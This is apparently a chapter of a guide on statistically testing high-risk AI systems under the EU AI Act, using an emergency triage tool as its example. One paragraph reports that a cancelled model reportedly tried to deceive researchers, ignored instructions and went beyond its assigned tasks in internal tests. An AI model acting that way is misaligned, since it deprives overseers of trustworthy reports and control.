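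*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result for the scores themselves. In triage, its three conditions are that the scores are calibrated in each group, that urgent patients have the same average score in both groups, and that non-urgent patients do too. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly. Even coming close to all three requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction, so a slightly better model does not remove the conflict.

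This conflict was behind a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high-risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both findings could be true because the groups reoffended at different rates, 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants in the data that Chouldechova analysed.

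The provider has to choose a measure by asking who is harmed by each kind of error. In court, a high-risk rating can bring a harsher penalty, so unequal false positive rates are a serious concern. In an emergency department, a flag brings faster care, so the patients most at risk are the urgent ones the tool misses. For triage, equal sensitivity across groups therefore probably matters more than equally reliable flags. The provider should record the chosen measure and the groups it applies to in the test plan.

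### Setting the acceptance threshold

The simplest threshold is an absolute level, such as a sensitivity of at least 90%. Anyone can check it, but a tool that flags everyone would also pass, so the provider needs to set a minimum specificity as well. Van Calster and colleagues object that a rule such as "at least 90% sensitivity" seems reasonable but can require very different cut-offs, depending on the base rate and the specificity. Those cut-offs imply very different views of how many false flags are acceptable to find one urgent patient. A provider that sets an absolute level should therefore check that it is consistent with the p the doctors chose.

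Another option is to require that results with the tool be no more than a stated margin worse than current practice. In the staged example, nurses caught 84% of urgent patients with the tool and would have caught 86% without it. The tool would pass with a margin of three percentage points and fail with a margin of one. Accepting any loss needs a reason, such as much shorter waits for everyone else. The comparison should be between nurses with and without the tool, not between nurses and the tool alone.

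Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues raise further difficulties with comparing a system to current practice. People differ in skill, so the provider has to decide whether to compare the system with an average professional or the best one. The score required also depends on the system's role. A system that replaces a dermatologist's check-ups should outperform dermatologists, whereas one that only supplements visits to a general practitioner may not need to. If a system does something entirely new, there is no current practice to compare it with.

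A provider can also set a ceiling on expected harm. Setting p at 5% implies that missing an urgent patient is 19 times as bad as a false flag. If each false flag counts as one unit of harm, the tool's 35 misses and 1,900 false flags add up to 35 × 19 + 1,900 = 2,565 units per 10,000 arrivals. Flagging nobody would cause 9,500 units. The provider might set the ceiling at 3,000.

This method allows sensible trade-offs, but also some that doctors may reject. A version with 60 misses and 1,400 false flags would score 2,540, slightly better than the present tool, although it would miss 25 more urgent patients. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that some people also object in principle to weighing a death against a health service's efficiency. A ceiling on harm is therefore safer when combined with a minimum sensitivity, both overall and in each important group. Whichever method the provider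 uses, the plan should specify how certain the result must be, since certainty depends on the number of test cases.

### Who decides

Under the EU AI Act, the provider decides what to measure and what score is good enough. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four choices behind an "appropriate" level of accuracy: which measures to use, how to balance them, what method and data to use for measuring, and where to set the threshold. Each choice involves a judgement about which errors matter most. For example, the triage tool would pass if the provider required a sensitivity of 90%, but fail if the provider required one in four of its flags to be correct. The researchers recommend reporting measures separately, because a combined score can hide how much weight each one received.

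Standards are unlikely to supply the missing thresholds. CEN-CENELEC's draft on risk management, prEN 18228, leaves them to the provider. It defines acceptable risk by "the current values of society", but makes the provider's management responsible for the policy on setting acceptability criteria. An annex covers criteria for interference with fundamental rights, and the draft describes consultation as useful for taking different views into account.

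The planned standard on accuracy, prEN 18229-4, is at an early stage. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards institute, dates the start of work to 4 August 2026. CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, which outlines the standard's scope, describes requirements and guidance that are not specific to any sector. The standard therefore seems unlikely to set a minimum sensitivity for emergency triage. CEN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a draft on computer vision, defines dozens of metrics and warns that a single universal metric would give misleading results. It bases the choice of metric on the context and the consequences of error.

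There is a good case for leaving the levels to providers, because no legislator could choose one error rate that suits lift doors, university admissions and emergency triage. A strict level could also keep out an imperfect system that is still better than what hospitals do now. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe’s Proposed AI Act*, argue that some of the most valuable systems, including those for medical triage, may also pose the highest risks because so much depends on their decisions. They favour judging risks in context and weighing the costs of precautions against the benefits.

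Companies sometimes hold back a product that falls short of their own standards. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its model GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help. But in internal tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend, it reportedly failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, citing The Wall Street Journal).

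One cancelled release is weak evidence that providers will be strict. OpenAI both set the passing score and judged the result, and outsiders rarely learn when a company lowers its passing score or releases a product that narrowly missed it. Fraser and Bello y Villarino warn that commercial providers have an interest in resolving uncertainty in ways that lower their costs. They also doubt that standards bodies, in which technology companies are heavily represented, have the legitimacy to decide how much risk to people's rights is acceptable.

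They propose more guidance from regulators and more say for the people affected. They also suggest the rule "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a provider must keep reducing a risk until the burden of the next precaution would be grossly disproportionate to that risk. Under this rule, a provider whose tool already met its acceptance threshold would still have to make a cheap fix that caught ten additional urgent patients.

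The triage tool's provider could let emergency doctors and patients' representatives with no stake in sales choose p and the minimum sensitivity for each group. The provider's engineers would then measure whether the tool meets those levels. The provider would remain legally responsible, but the people who profit when the tool passes would no longer decide alone how many missed patients are acceptable.

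## How many test cases are needed?

The triage tool flagged 465 of 500 urgent patients, a sensitivity of 93%. If the provider had drawn its 10,000 arrivals from different weeks, it might have measured 91% or 95% with the same tool. Patients depend on the tool's true sensitivity, the share it would flag of all the urgent patients it might be used on, and a test only estimates that share. More cases make the estimate more precise, but each one costs money because somebody has to establish how urgent the patient really was.

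### Confidence intervals

A confidence interval is a range around a test result that allows for chance. If testers repeated a test many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. For a proportion p measured on n independent cases, the usual formula is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n)

The square root is the standard error, which measures how far results typically stray from the truth by chance. About 95% of results fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. For the tool's sensitivity, n is 500 because only the urgent patients can show how many urgent cases it misses. The standard error is 1.14 percentage points, so the interval runs from 90.8% to 95.2%. The specificity of 80% was measured on 9,500 non-urgent patients and has a margin of only 0.8 points.

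Rearranging the formula gives the number of cases for a chosen margin d:

n = 1.96² × p(1−p)/d²

For an expected sensitivity of 93% and a margin of three percentage points, the test needs 3.84 × 0.93 × 0.07/0.03², or about 278 urgent patients. With one urgent patient in every twenty arrivals, the provider needs about 5,560 arrivals to find that many. A margin of one point requires nine times as many arrivals, about 50,000.

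The interval allows only for chance in which records were selected. If the doctors who labelled the records overlooked some urgent patients, or if every record came from one unusually careful hospital, the result could be wrong by much more than the margin. A larger test with the same fault would produce a narrower interval around the wrong figure.

### The chance of passing

Suppose the threshold is a sensitivity of 90%. If the provider passes the tool whenever its measured sensitivity is at least 90%, a tool whose true sensitivity is below 90% is more likely to pass a small test than a large one. With 100 urgent patients, a tool with a true sensitivity of 89% would pass about 45% of the time. A stricter rule requires the whole confidence interval to lie above 90%. This rule fits the stricter reading of the AI Act's "probabilistic thresholds" and gives the provider a reason to collect enough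 cases.

Under the stricter rule, 278 urgent patients are too few. With a margin of three points, the whole interval is above 90% only if the measured sensitivity is above about 93%. A tool whose true sensitivity is 93% would therefore fail about half the time.

Statisticians call the probability that a test detects a real difference its power. Here it is the chance that a good enough tool passes. For a power of 80%, the number of urgent patients is:

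n = [(1.96 × √(p₀(1−p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1−p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

The threshold is p₀ and the tool's true sensitivity is p₁. The value 1.96 limits the chance of passing a tool that only just reaches 90% to about 2.5%, and 0.84 sets the power at 80%. With p₀ at 90% and p₁ at 93%, n is about 716 urgent patients, which requires about 14,300 arrivals. The simple interval gives a smaller n, about 568, but is slightly too lenient when the true sensitivity is close to 100%.

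The test on 500 urgent patients does meet the stricter rule. The provider was a little lucky, though, because a tool with a true sensitivity of 93% would fail a test of that size about two times in five.

The number depends heavily on how far the tool exceeds the threshold:

| True sensitivity | Urgent patients for an 80% chance of passing | Arrivals |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 95% | 239 | 4,780 |
| 93% | 716 | 14,320 |
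| 91% | 6,870 | 137,400 |

A provider whose tool is barely good enough may find it cheaper to improve the tool than to prove that it passes. The provider also has to guess the tool's true sensitivity before the test. The result on the tuning set is a starting point, but it tends to be too high, so it is safer to plan for a somewhat lower figure. The test plan should also fix the number of cases. If the provider keeps adding patients until the whole interval is above 90%, a poor tool has several chances to pass by luck.

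### Small groups

Suppose 4% of arrivals speak little of the local language, and one in twenty of them is urgent. The test on 10,000 arrivals would include only about 20 urgent patients from this group. If the tool flagged 19 of them, the measured sensitivity would be 95%, but the confidence interval would run from about 75% to almost 100%. For a margin of three points, the provider again needs 278 urgent patients from the group, and finding them among ordinary arrivals would take about 139,000 records. Testers therefore oversample rare groups, collecting more of their records than a random sample would contain.

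A small sample can still reveal a serious fault. In the earlier example, the tool flagged 28 of 40 urgent infants, or 70%. The confidence interval is wide, from roughly 55% to 82%, but all of it lies below 90%. The provider therefore has good evidence that the tool is inadequate for infants. It would need to test far more infants to show that a corrected version was adequate.

Separate thresholds for several groups also make it harder for a good tool to pass. If a tool has an 80% chance of passing in each of five groups with no patients in common, its chance of passing in all five is only 33%. The provider can collect more cases in each group, or choose in advance a few groups that must meet a formal threshold and report results for the others with their intervals.

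### Models that give probabilities

Testing the triage tool's probabilities can take more cases than testing its flags. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 tests of a model that predicts whether hospital patients with covid-19 will deteriorate, assuming that its probabilities were exactly right. Each test had 100 patients, about 43 of whom deteriorated. Among patients given a risk below 5%, the estimated share who deteriorated ranged from about 0 to 30% across the tests, so a hospital relying on one of them could easily have rejected a perfectly calibrated model.

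Medical researchers have often used a rule of thumb instead of calculating the sample size. *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) tested six published models on repeated samples from a large dataset. It recommends at least 100 events, and ideally 200 or more, where an event is a patient who has the outcome the model predicts.

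About 100 events are enough to estimate some measures precisely, but not others. *External validation of clinical prediction models* (Snell, Archer and colleagues, 2021) simulated tests of a model for diagnosing blood clots in deep veins. With about 100 events, the confidence interval for AUROC, which measures how well the model ranks patients by risk, was only 0.09 wide on average. The interval for the calibration slope, which shows whether the model's probabilities are too extreme, was 0.46 wide, and still 0.33 wide with 200 events. The slope should be 1, and a lower value means that the model's high predictions are too high and its low predictions too low.

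Riley and colleagues replace the rule of thumb with a calculation for each model. Testers first state the share of patients with the outcome, the AUROC, the calibration and the spread of predicted probabilities they expect in the new population, and decide how narrow each confidence interval should be. They then calculate how many patients they need for each of four measures (the ratio of observed to expected cases, the calibration slope, AUROC and net benefit) and use the largest of the four numbers.

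The covid-19 model needed a new test after vaccines were introduced. Estimating its calibration slope required 949 patients, of whom about 408 would deteriorate. No other measure required more than 423 patients. In simulated tests with 949 patients, the calibration curves differed by 5 to 15 percentage points over most of the range. With 100 patients who deteriorated, they differed by 20 to 25 points. Narrowing the interval for the slope from a width of 0.3 to 0.2 would have required 2,137 patients, which the researchers thought hard to justify for a fairly small gain.

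The triage tool's provider has to calculate its own sample size rather than use 949, because only 5% of arrivals are urgent, whereas 43% of patients in the covid-19 example had the outcome. It should also allow for incomplete records. If 5% of the covid-19 patients were likely to lack an outcome or a prediction, the researchers would recruit 999 instead of 949.

Later work extends the method. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models* adds calculations for models that, like the triage tool, turn a probability into a yes-or-no classification at a cut-off. In the covid-19 example, estimating the calibration slope still required the most patients. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) lets testers express their uncertainty about the model's performance as a range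 of plausible values instead of relying on a single guess.

These methods mostly aim for a precise estimate rather than a good chance of passing. *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* (Pavlou, Qu and colleagues, 2021) covers both aims, including the power to detect a difference from a target value. For subgroups, a recent three-part series by Riley and colleagues, cited in *Incorporating Missing Data Considerations into Sample Size Calculations* (2026), deals with "fair and precise" models. But the series covers the data needed to develop or update a model, so a tester who wants reliable figures for infants probably has to repeat the validation calculation for infants alone.

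### Cases that resemble one another

All the formulas so far assume independent cases. Patients from the same hospital are not fully independent, because they share its receptionists, its software and its way of recording complaints. If one hospital's receptionists abbreviate "shortness of breath" in a way the tool cannot read, the tool will miss many patients there for the same reason, and testers will learn little from the tenth miss that they did not learn from the first.

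Statisticians estimate the loss with the design effect, which for clusters of equal size is 1 + (m − 1) × ρ. Here m is the number of cases in each cluster, and ρ, the intracluster correlation, is the share of total variation that comes from differences between clusters. Dividing the total number of cases by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would be equally informative.

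Suppose the provider collects 720 urgent patients, 72 from each of ten hospitals, and ρ is 0.02. The design effect is 1 + 71 × 0.02 = 2.42, so the 720 patients give only as much information as about 298 independent ones. The provider thinks it has an 80% chance of passing, but its actual chance is little more than 50%. If it collected ten times as many patients from the same ten hospitals, the effective sample size would rise only to about 468. If it instead took eight patients from each of 90 hospitals, it would still have 720 patients, but the effective sample size would be 632.

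The same problem arises when one person visits the department six times, or when testers reword a complaint in ten ways and count ten cases. Testers can keep the related cases, but should calculate the standard error from the differences between hospitals, patients or original complaints. This standard error is unreliable when there are very few clusters, and data from three hospitals provide little evidence about a fourth.

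### Rare failures

Some failures are so rare that a test will probably contain none. If a system fails with probability p on each independent case, the chance of no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean test, at 95% confidence, is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n, which is called the rule of three. If the triage tool misses no strokes in 10,000 arrivals, testers can be 95% confident that it misses a stroke in fewer than 3 of every 10,000 arrivals.

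To show that the tool misses a stroke in fewer than one in 20,000 arrivals, the provider therefore needs 60,000 arrivals without a miss. A single miss raises the number needed to about 95,000. Even a tool with half the allowed miss rate would have only a 22% chance of getting through 60,000 arrivals without a miss.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the American research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse than human drivers, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

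That is the best case, because it assumes nobody dies. If the cars' true death rate were 20% below the human one, they would have to drive about 5 billion miles for a 50% chance of demonstrating the difference, and more than 11 billion for an 80% chance. The same fleet would need about 500 years to drive 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before launch. They wrote that developers would need other methods, such as simulation and tests of particular scenarios, but doubted that even these would remove the uncertainty.

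For some failures, testers can save effort by collecting only the relevant cases. If one arrival in 200 has a stroke and the limit is one missed stroke in 20,000 arrivals, the system may miss no more than 1% of strokes. By the rule of three, 300 stroke records without a miss would show that it meets this limit. An ordinary sample would need about 60,000 arrivals to include 300 strokes, but hospitals can find that many in their archives without labelling the rest. Testers can use this method only for dangers that somebody has already identified.

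### Waymo's driverless miles

Waymo, an American robotaxi company, has published an analysis of 271.3 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area through June 2026. The cars were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Their rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths was 95% lower.

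The second figure is based on only about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. A 95% interval for a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be as low as 85%. Chance is therefore not a plausible explanation for the result. Kalra and Paddock's estimate of billions of miles was for detecting a 20% improvement in deaths, which are much rarer than injuries. Detecting a very large difference takes far fewer miles.

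Waymo's total almost equals the 275 million miles in the RAND report, but it is not enough to draw a conclusion about deaths. The RAND figure applies only if there are no deaths. Waymo acknowledges that it has too few miles for a statistical comparison of fatal crashes, and it counts them together with serious injuries. The analysis also excludes freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow.

The analysis combines many software versions, because splitting the miles between versions would leave too few for each. The 82% is therefore an average over several years, weighted towards the more recent ones, when most of the driving took place. A new version could be worse, and it might take many millions of miles to notice. Waymo says that it uses a separate safety assessment to decide whether to release a version, and uses the crash figures as a check afterwards.

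Choices about what to count add uncertainty that the interval leaves out. People do not report every crash to the police, so Waymo raised the human figure for injury crashes using a national estimate that 32% go unreported, but the true share may differ between cities. The human benchmark also includes drunk and tired drivers. This makes it suitable for a comparison with present-day traffic, but it does not show whether Waymo's cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo publishes its crash and mileage data, so others can check the calculation.

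Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is funded by insurers, read reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars from 2021 to 2024. They judged that only 22% were serious enough for an ordinary driver to report to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had (IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026)). The 95% confidence interval for that reduction would be roughly 59% to 75%, accounting only for chance variation in the count of 64.

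The results varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the sample there was small. The pooled figure is good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers in the cities studied, but it is weaker evidence about a new city, just as results from ten hospitals are a poor guide to an eleventh that works differently.

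### Tests of language models

Developers of language models often publish scores without error bars, so readers comparing two models can't tell which differences are larger than chance would produce. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting standard errors, and adjusting them when questions come in related groups, such as several questions about one passage of text.

Miller also recommends comparing two models question by question. Suppose an old version of the triage tool flags 465 of 500 urgent patients and a new one flags 475. If each version was tested on different patients, the two-point difference would have a margin of error of about 2.9 points, so it could easily be chance. If both were tested on the same patients, and the new version flagged 14 whom the old one missed but missed 4 whom the old one flagged, the margin would shrink to about 1.7 points, and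 the improvement would probably be real. Pairing helps because many patients are easy for both versions or hard for both.

The usual formula for an interval relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, warn that the formula produces intervals that are too narrow on small test sets. In an extreme case, if a model answers all of 50 questions correctly, the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, as if the model could never fail, although by the rule of three its error rate could be as high as 6%. Bayesian intervals and some older methods for proportions avoid this problem and are no harder to compute. The warning is relevant to Singapore's pilot, where most testers ran only a few hundred cases.

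Testers may also be tempted to count repeated runs of the same question as extra cases. Suppose the part of the triage tool that reads complaints handles 90% of 300 test complaints correctly. Suppose also that two thirds of the variation in its results comes from some complaints being harder than others, and one third from differences between runs. These margins follow:

| Test | Answers to grade | Margin for new complaints |
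|---|---:|---:|
| 300 complaints, one run each | 300 | 3.4 points |
| 300 complaints, ten runs each | 3,000 | 2.8 points |
| 3,000 complaints, one run each | 3,000 | 1.1 points |

Repeating the runs averages out the model's inconsistency, but every run uses the same 300 complaints. If those complaints happen to be easier than most, more runs will not reveal it.

The right margin depends on which kind of accuracy testers want to measure. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which separates a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. With ten runs of each complaint, the margin would be about 0.6 points for accuracy on the test complaints and 2.8 points for accuracy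 on the wider population. A hospital needs to know the accuracy on the wider population, because its patients will not use the wording of the 300 test complaints.

Keller and colleagues propose statistical models that estimate how difficult each question is and how much of the variation comes from each source. The provider of the triage tool could use these estimates from a small pilot to plan the main test. If complaints differ greatly in difficulty, the provider should include more complaints. If the same complaint often gets different results, more runs are worthwhile, and the provider may also have to make the tool more consistent before testing it again.

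## What makes a test dataset representative?

A test can include thousands of cases and still mislead if those cases differ from the people the system will be used on. In 1936, the American magazine *Literary Digest* received more than two million replies to its election poll and predicted the wrong president. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) recounts that the pollster George Gallup blamed the error on a focus on sample size rather than representativeness.

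Almost everyone agrees that test data should be representative, but the word has several meanings. A dataset that is representative in one sense can be a poor choice in another.

### Three meanings

| Meaning | Test set for the triage tool | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Miniature of the population | Random arrivals, so each group has the same share as in real life | How often will the tool make mistakes in ordinary use? |
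| Coverage | Some arrivals of every relevant kind, however rare | Are there kinds of patient or situation in which the tool fails? |
| Adequate numbers in each group | Several hundred urgent patients from each important group | How well does the tool work for each group? |

The statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller found even more meanings when they surveyed uses of the term in 1979 and 1980. One was a "typical" example, and another was a claim with no reasoning behind it. Researchers still make such unsupported claims. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, read 108 papers that introduced new datasets at a leading AI conference in 2021. The researchers appealed to coverage in 66 papers and to a miniature in 15. In 10, they asserted that their data were representative without giving a reason.

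Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard also compared miniature and coverage samples by training simple models to predict income from US census data. Each sample contained about 31,000 Californians. The miniature samples matched California's mix of age, sex and race, while the coverage samples deliberately favoured people with unusual combinations of characteristics. Models trained on the miniature samples predicted other Californians' incomes better, with a mean squared error of 0.79 against 0.83. But models trained on the coverage samples did better in 41 of the 50 other places tested (49 states and Puerto Rico), and their predictions differed less between White and Native American people.

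The experiment was about training data, but testers face a similar choice. A test set full of unusual patients is good for finding weaknesses, but the system's average score on it will not reflect how well the system performs across the whole population.

No test set can match the population in every respect. Five age bands, two sexes, four languages, three means of arrival and twenty kinds of complaint make 2,400 combinations, so a test with 500 urgent patients would include no one from most of them. Chasalow and Levy cite a story by Jorge Luis Borges in which a group tries to assemble a congress that represents everyone, and finds that it would have to include the whole world. Testers therefore have to decide which characteristics matter, and the risk analysis is the natural place to look for them.

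In 1934, the statistician Jerzy Neyman suggested a way around part of the conflict by applying the word "representative" to the sampling method instead of the sample. A sample can then contain a much larger share of infants than the patient population does, provided that testers know each patient's chance of selection and correct for it.

### Building the sample

The provider starts by defining the target population, which follows from the intended purpose. For the triage tool, the population is everyone who will arrive at the emergency departments that use the tool. Nobody has a list of future patients, so the provider needs a sampling frame, a list of real cases to draw from. The frame might be last year's arrivals at twenty hospitals.

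The sampling frame will differ from the target population, and the provider should find out how. Hospitals that volunteer their records may be mostly large university hospitals. Patients who gave up and left may have no recorded outcome, although some were probably urgent cases that the old triage system missed. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite an investigation of the patient data used to train clinical AI in the United States. It found that 71% of studies used patients from at least one of three states (California, Massachusetts and New York), while 34 states contributed no patients.

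Next, the provider divides the frame into non-overlapping groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. Dividing by age is easy because reception staff record it. Records may not identify patients who speak little of the local language, so the provider might have to use interpreter bookings as a rough substitute.

The provider then oversamples the small groups. Suppose the frame has 100,000 arrivals, of whom 8,000 are infants under two. The provider draws half the infants but only a tenth of everyone else:

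| | Infants | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Arrivals in the frame | 8,000 | 92,000 | 100,000 |
| Arrivals drawn | 4,000 | 9,200 | 13,200 |
| Weight | 2 | 10 | |
| Urgent patients in the sample | 200 | 460 | 660 |
| Urgent patients flagged | 140 | 437 | 577 |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 95% | 87% unweighted |

The unweighted 87% is too low as an estimate for ordinary use, because infants make up 30% of the urgent patients in the sample but only 8% of those in the frame. To correct it, testers weight each patient by the inverse of the chance of selection. Each sampled infant stands for two infants in the frame, and each older patient for ten people:

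Sensitivity = (140 × 2 + 437 × 10) / (200 × 2 + 460 × 10) = 4,650/5,000 = 93%

The provider now has a sound overall figure and a much more precise one for infants than before. Testing on 200 urgent infants, instead of the 40 in the earlier example, reduces the margin of error for sensitivity in this group from about 14 percentage points to about 6. The provider should report both the overall figure and the figure for infants.

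A hospital can use the group figures to estimate the tool's sensitivity for its own patients. If infants make up 20% of its urgent patients, the estimate is 0.20 × 70% + 0.80 × 95% = 90%, assuming the tool works as well within each group there as it did in the test.

Survey researchers have long worked this way. One American health survey that Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard mention oversampled Black people, Hispanic people and young adults, then used weights to restore their true shares. However, weights cannot make up for a group that is missing from the sampling frame. If none of the twenty hospitals treats children, reweighting their data will not show how the tool performs on children.

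### Face analysis

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) found that two standard test sets for face analysis underrepresented darker-skinned people. Lighter-skinned people made up about 80% of one set and 86% of the other. They therefore assembled 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, with a better balance of sex and skin type, and used them to test three companies' software for classifying a face as male or female. The highest error rate among the three was 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

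*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test after the companies had updated their software. Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5%. Amazon's software, which the first study had not included, had an error rate of 31% for the same group. Publishing the results for each group seems to have led the named companies to fix a fault that an average score had hidden, but it did not fix the problem across the industry.

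These error rates are now out of date, and they concern guessing a person's sex rather than recognising who someone is. In 2019 NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms and found that false matches between different people were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, though the gap varied greatly between algorithms. In December 2025 the British government published tests by the National Physical Laboratory of a face-search tool that police used. At some settings, the tool produced more false matches for Black and Asian people than for white people.

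Chasalow and Levy mention "user-representative sets", in which every subgroup of users has the same number of cases. Such a set works well for comparing groups. But its overall score reflects an imaginary population in which all the groups are the same size, so testers still need to weight the results by group to estimate the error rate in real use.

### What the AI Act requires

Article 10(3) of the EU AI Act is compatible with all three meanings. Datasets must have "appropriate statistical properties", including, where applicable, for the groups of people on whom the system will be used. This suggests that a dataset should include enough people from each group. Paragraph 4 adds that data must reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of the intended use, as far as the intended purpose requires. A triage tool sold to rural hospitals therefore probably needs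 to be tested on rural patients.

A provider may meet these criteria by combining datasets, such as a random sample to estimate the overall error rate, an extra sample of infants to estimate the rate for that group, and a set of staged cases to cover rare situations. However, the wording does not clearly stop a provider from arguing that varied training data make up for a narrow test set. Accepting that argument would defeat the purpose of testing, because patients who appear only in the training data add nothing to the independent evaluation.

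Paragraph 2 lists what the provider's data practices must address, including where the data came from, why any personal data were originally collected, how people labelled and cleaned the data, and whether there are enough suitable data. The provider must also state its assumptions about what the data measure. For the triage tool, one assumption might be that admission to intensive care within a day shows that a patient's case was urgent. The provider must look for biases likely to harm people or lead to unlawful discrimination, take measures against them, and identify gaps in the data and ways to fill them. Under paragraph 6, these duties and the quality criteria also apply to the test data of systems that involve no training.

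The Act does not define "sufficiently representative", but a planned standard, prEN 18284, should help. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, it will contain metrics and methods for assessing the representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness of training, validation and test data. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025) outlines a draft with chapters on raw data, annotations, and the release, maintenance and retirement of datasets. Davenport, who convened the working group, was still asking for help with measures of bias for the companion standard, prEN 18283.

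According to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to run, the group aimed to send both drafts to the European Commission by 15 June, before the public enquiry. Until the standards are ready, providers have to justify their own choice of groups and numbers.

### Using sensitive data to find bias

The provider has to know patients' ethnicity to check whether the triage tool misses more urgent patients from one ethnic group than another. EU data protection law restricts the use of special categories of personal data, which include ethnic origin, health and political opinions. The AI Act originally dealt with this problem in Article 10(5). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deleted that paragraph and put a broader permission in a new Article 4a.

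Article 4a lets providers of high-risk systems use such data, exceptionally, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must also meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- Technical limits prevent re-use, and the provider applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
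- No other party receives or gains access to the data.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The provider's records explain why using the data was strictly necessary and why other data would not have been enough.

The new article extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI, if the possible bias is likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. It does not oblige them to look for bias. In January 2026, while lawmakers were debating the change, the EU's data protection bodies recommended keeping the strict necessity test and clearly limiting the scope, as National Law Review reported. The final text kept the test. According to the recitals, the permission should apply before the high-risk duties do, so that providers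 can prepare.

Two of the conditions can make good testing harder. The ban on access by other parties appears to stop the provider from sending patients' ethnicity data to an outside testing firm. A hospital, as a deployer, might instead run the check on its own records and give the provider only the totals. The deletion rule may also prevent the provider from later repeating the test on the same patients, because it would no longer have their ethnicity data.

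Standards will probably not help much here. Davenport explained that the working group was not standardising the old Article 10(5) because it was a permission rather than a requirement, and because the group did not know how to standardise phrases such as "strictly necessary".

### Covering the conditions of use

Representative test data must also reflect the conditions in which a system operates. A self-driving car has to cope with darkness, rain, fog, animals and faded road markings, and an ordinary month of driving may include few of the difficult combinations of these conditions.

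Developers and regulators therefore compile catalogues of scenarios. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, includes tests in which another car cuts in, or in which the car ahead changes lane and reveals a stationary obstacle. Testers can vary the speeds and distances in each scenario. A catalogue makes sure that rare dangers get tested, but its pass rate doesn't measure how often the system would crash on real roads. To estimate that, testers would have to weight each scenario by how often it occurs there, just as the triage provider weights infants.

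Even a long catalogue can miss combinations of values. Researchers at NIST developed a measure of this called combinatorial coverage. *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing*, by Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, defines it as the proportion of valid combinations of values, taking *t* variables at a time, that the tests include.

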